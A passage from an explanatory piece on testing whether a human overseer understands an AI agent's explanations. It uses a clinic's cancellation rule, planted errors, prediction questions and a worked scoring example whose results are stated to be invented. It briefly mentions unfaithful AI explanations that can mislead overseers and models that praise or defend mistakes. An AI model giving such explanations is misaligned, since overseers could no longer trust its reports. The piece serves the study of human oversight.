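Changing one thing at a time makes a wrong answer easier to interpret. If the agent had also switched to physiotherapy, it couldn't have told whether the overseer had misread the limit or thought physiotherapy had a different rule. Quoting her exact words prevents the agent from correcting them without saying so. If she says "a day's notice" and the agent answers with "24 hours by the clock", it has removed the evidence of her mistake.

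Neutral replies were the hardest to achieve. Language models tend to praise right answers, and a student can also tell from a reply's length or warmth that the answer was right. The model praised students more when Cho gave it a list of phrases to avoid. Requiring the reply to a right answer to be indistinguishable from the reply to a wrong one worked better. Under that rule, none of the agent's 16 replies contained praise in eight conversations designed to draw it.

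Cho's agent also records a *cave*, when someone abandons a correct answer after a single change to the case. An ordinary test would count that first answer as a success. A manager who caves might also give in to an agent that confidently defends a mistake, as many people did when they questioned a single AI consultant about COVID-19.

No real student has used the agent. Cho tested it on simulated students and wrote both their roles and the scoring rules, so the results are little evidence of how people would react. A real student might give up her answer because being questioned feels like a hint that she is wrong, even if the agent's tone is neutral. An early comparison also suggests that the score depends on which model is the examiner. Given the same instructions, one model gave 1 point out of 6 to a simulated student who pasted in ready-made answers, while another gave 4 points and a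 bonus.

The rules also conflict somewhat with using explain-back to teach. A nurse corrects a parent's mistake immediately because the parent needs to know the right dose, whereas an examiner waits because a correction would give away later answers. The clinic's agent could both test and teach by asking its questions first, then correcting her mistakes before she can approve the change.

### Planted errors, predictions and new problems

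Planting an error in an explanation tests whether an overseer will notice when an explanation is wrong, which is a large part of her job. As with the silent defects in the programming experiment, the tester knows where the error is and can count how often people miss it. Some of the explanations must be correct, because otherwise someone who objects to everything would get a perfect score.

The choice of error determines what the test can reveal. If the agent's message said that late cancellations go to the waiting list because patients may not see a text in time, the manager could spot the contradiction without knowing what "late" means. The tester could instead add a false example of a patient cancelling Monday's 3 p.m. appointment at noon on Sunday and the slot going to reception. A manager who read the rule correctly should object, while one who thinks in working days would take the example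 as confirming their reading.

In a working clinic, a planted error that the overseer misses could reach real patients, so the tester has to reveal each one before the change takes effect. Overseers may also become more alert while they expect planted errors and relax when the tests stop.

A test in which the overseer predicts the AI's behavior on new cases is harder to pass by close reading alone, because she has to combine the explanation with what she knows about each case and give a definite answer. An unfaithful explanation can mislead even a careful overseer, so the tester also needs a way to tell whether a wrong prediction comes from her misunderstanding or from a flaw in the explanation.

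The strongest test is whether the overseer can apply the AI's reasoning to cases the AI hasn't already worked through for her. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports a demanding version of this test in chess. The researchers studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that mastered the game by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from it that seemed to go beyond what human players knew, and chose positions that represented each one. Four top grandmasters who studied the concepts got better at solving such positions.

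The grandmasters had to find good moves, which they couldn't have done just by restating an explanation fluently. The result is good evidence that people can learn something new from a system that is better than they are. But it comes from only four players, who may have improved partly through practice with unusual positions, and a player can find the right move for a different reason than the system's. The grandmasters were also among the best in the world at the task, whereas the clinic manager doesn't read code.

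She could take a similar test on the part of the reasoning that she can judge. Suppose the clinic plans to phone patients on the waiting list instead of texting them. If she has understood that the limit exists because a text may go unread, she should see that phoning might justify a shorter limit. If she insists on 24 hours because that is the rule, she probably hasn't understood the reason for it.

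This problem tests whether the overseer understands the argument for the rule. The tester needs prediction questions to find out whether she can anticipate the agent's next decision.

### A worked test for the clinic

The following test is an illustration, and all its results are invented. Suppose the company that sells the clinic's agent wants to know whether managers understand the agent's messages. It recruits managers from similar clinics and shows half of them the message about cancelled slots. The others form a control group, who see the original request but not the message. Everyone then answers 20 questions with four options each:

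- Twelve ask where the program will send a slot after an ordinary weekday cancellation.
- Four ask the same about weekends and public holidays, where a working day and 24 hours by the clock give different answers.
- Four ask what limit the agent would choose if it got a changed request. In one of them, reminders go out 72 hours before the appointment.

The company finds the right answers by running the program on the first 16 cases and giving the agent each changed request afresh. It should repeat those requests several times and drop any question on which the agent's response keeps changing.

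The clinic manager gets 15 of the 20 questions right, or 75%. Someone who guessed every answer would average 25%, so the company corrects her score for guessing:

corrected score = (share correct − share expected from guessing) ÷ (1 − share expected from guessing)

= (0.75 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.67

The correction assumes she either knew an answer or picked one of the four options at random. If so, she knew about 13 answers and guessed the other seven, getting nearly two right by luck.

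The control group is a stricter comparison than guessing, because an experienced manager can predict a good deal from common sense. If the control group averages 50% and the managers who read the message average 75%, the message raised scores by 25 points (the simulatability gain) and removed half of the errors (the normalised gain).

Twenty questions are too few to measure one person's understanding precisely. A 95% confidence interval for the manager's score runs from roughly 53% to 89%, or from about 38% to 85% after the correction for guessing, so she could have understood less than half of what the questions cover or most of it. Luck could also explain her score more easily if she began with the control group's knowledge than if she was only guessing. A manager who could answer 60% of such questions without the message would get 15 or more right about one time in eight.

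With 80 questions and the same score of 75%, the interval would shrink to about 65–83%, but few managers would answer that many. To judge the message rather than one manager, the company can test more people. If scores typically vary by about 15 points from person to person, about 35 managers in each group would usually be enough to detect a 10-point difference between groups.

Knowing which questions she got wrong is more useful than knowing her total score. Suppose her five errors were on the four questions about weekends and holidays and the one about 72-hour reminders. She applied a consistent misreading rather than guessing, so the correction for guessing gives a misleading picture of what she knows. The company could prevent this misreading by adding one sentence to the message. If the company had only checked her score against a 70% pass mark, she would have passed and the mix-up on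 Monday morning would still have happened.

Her error about the reminders, by contrast, came from the message. She answered 24 hours, as it implied, but the agent chose 72. The company should therefore mark every answer twice, once against what the message implies (uptake) and once against what happens (prediction). She scores 16 on uptake and 15 on prediction, and the explanation caused the one-point difference.

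The company also asks her how sure she is of each answer, from 25% for a pure guess to 100%. She averages 91%, which is 16 points higher than her score. More importantly, she is almost as sure when she is wrong (88% on average) as when she is right (92%). Another manager with the same score who averaged 92% on her right answers but only 40% on her wrong ones would be a safer overseer, because she would know when to ask for help.

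So far, the test covers only what the manager knows about the agent and the program. To check whether the understanding is mutual, the company has the agent predict her answer to each question before it sees any of them. An agent that always predicted the correct answer would match 15 of her 20 answers without knowing anything about her, so the company should look at the five she gets wrong. After a single message and a click, the agent has no particular reason to expect any of those errors. But if they have chatted and she has mentioned working days, it should predict that she will send Sunday's cancellation to reception.

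The company should also get predictions from a copy of the agent that hasn't seen the chat, because a language model may already know that managers often count in working days. If the copy predicts her errors just as well, the agent learned nothing about her from the conversation. Either way, an agent that expects her to misread the rule should explain it again before she approves it.

To check the manager's side of this, the company could ask her whether the agent has been told that reception fills weekend slots by hand. If she wrongly says yes, she will expect the agent's rule to allow for weekends even though it can't.

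The clinic doesn't need all of this for one approval. The manager could answer a single question about a Sunday cancellation in ten seconds, and her answer would expose her misreading. It is hard to know which question to ask, but a company that had tested a few dozen managers could build that question into the approval screen.
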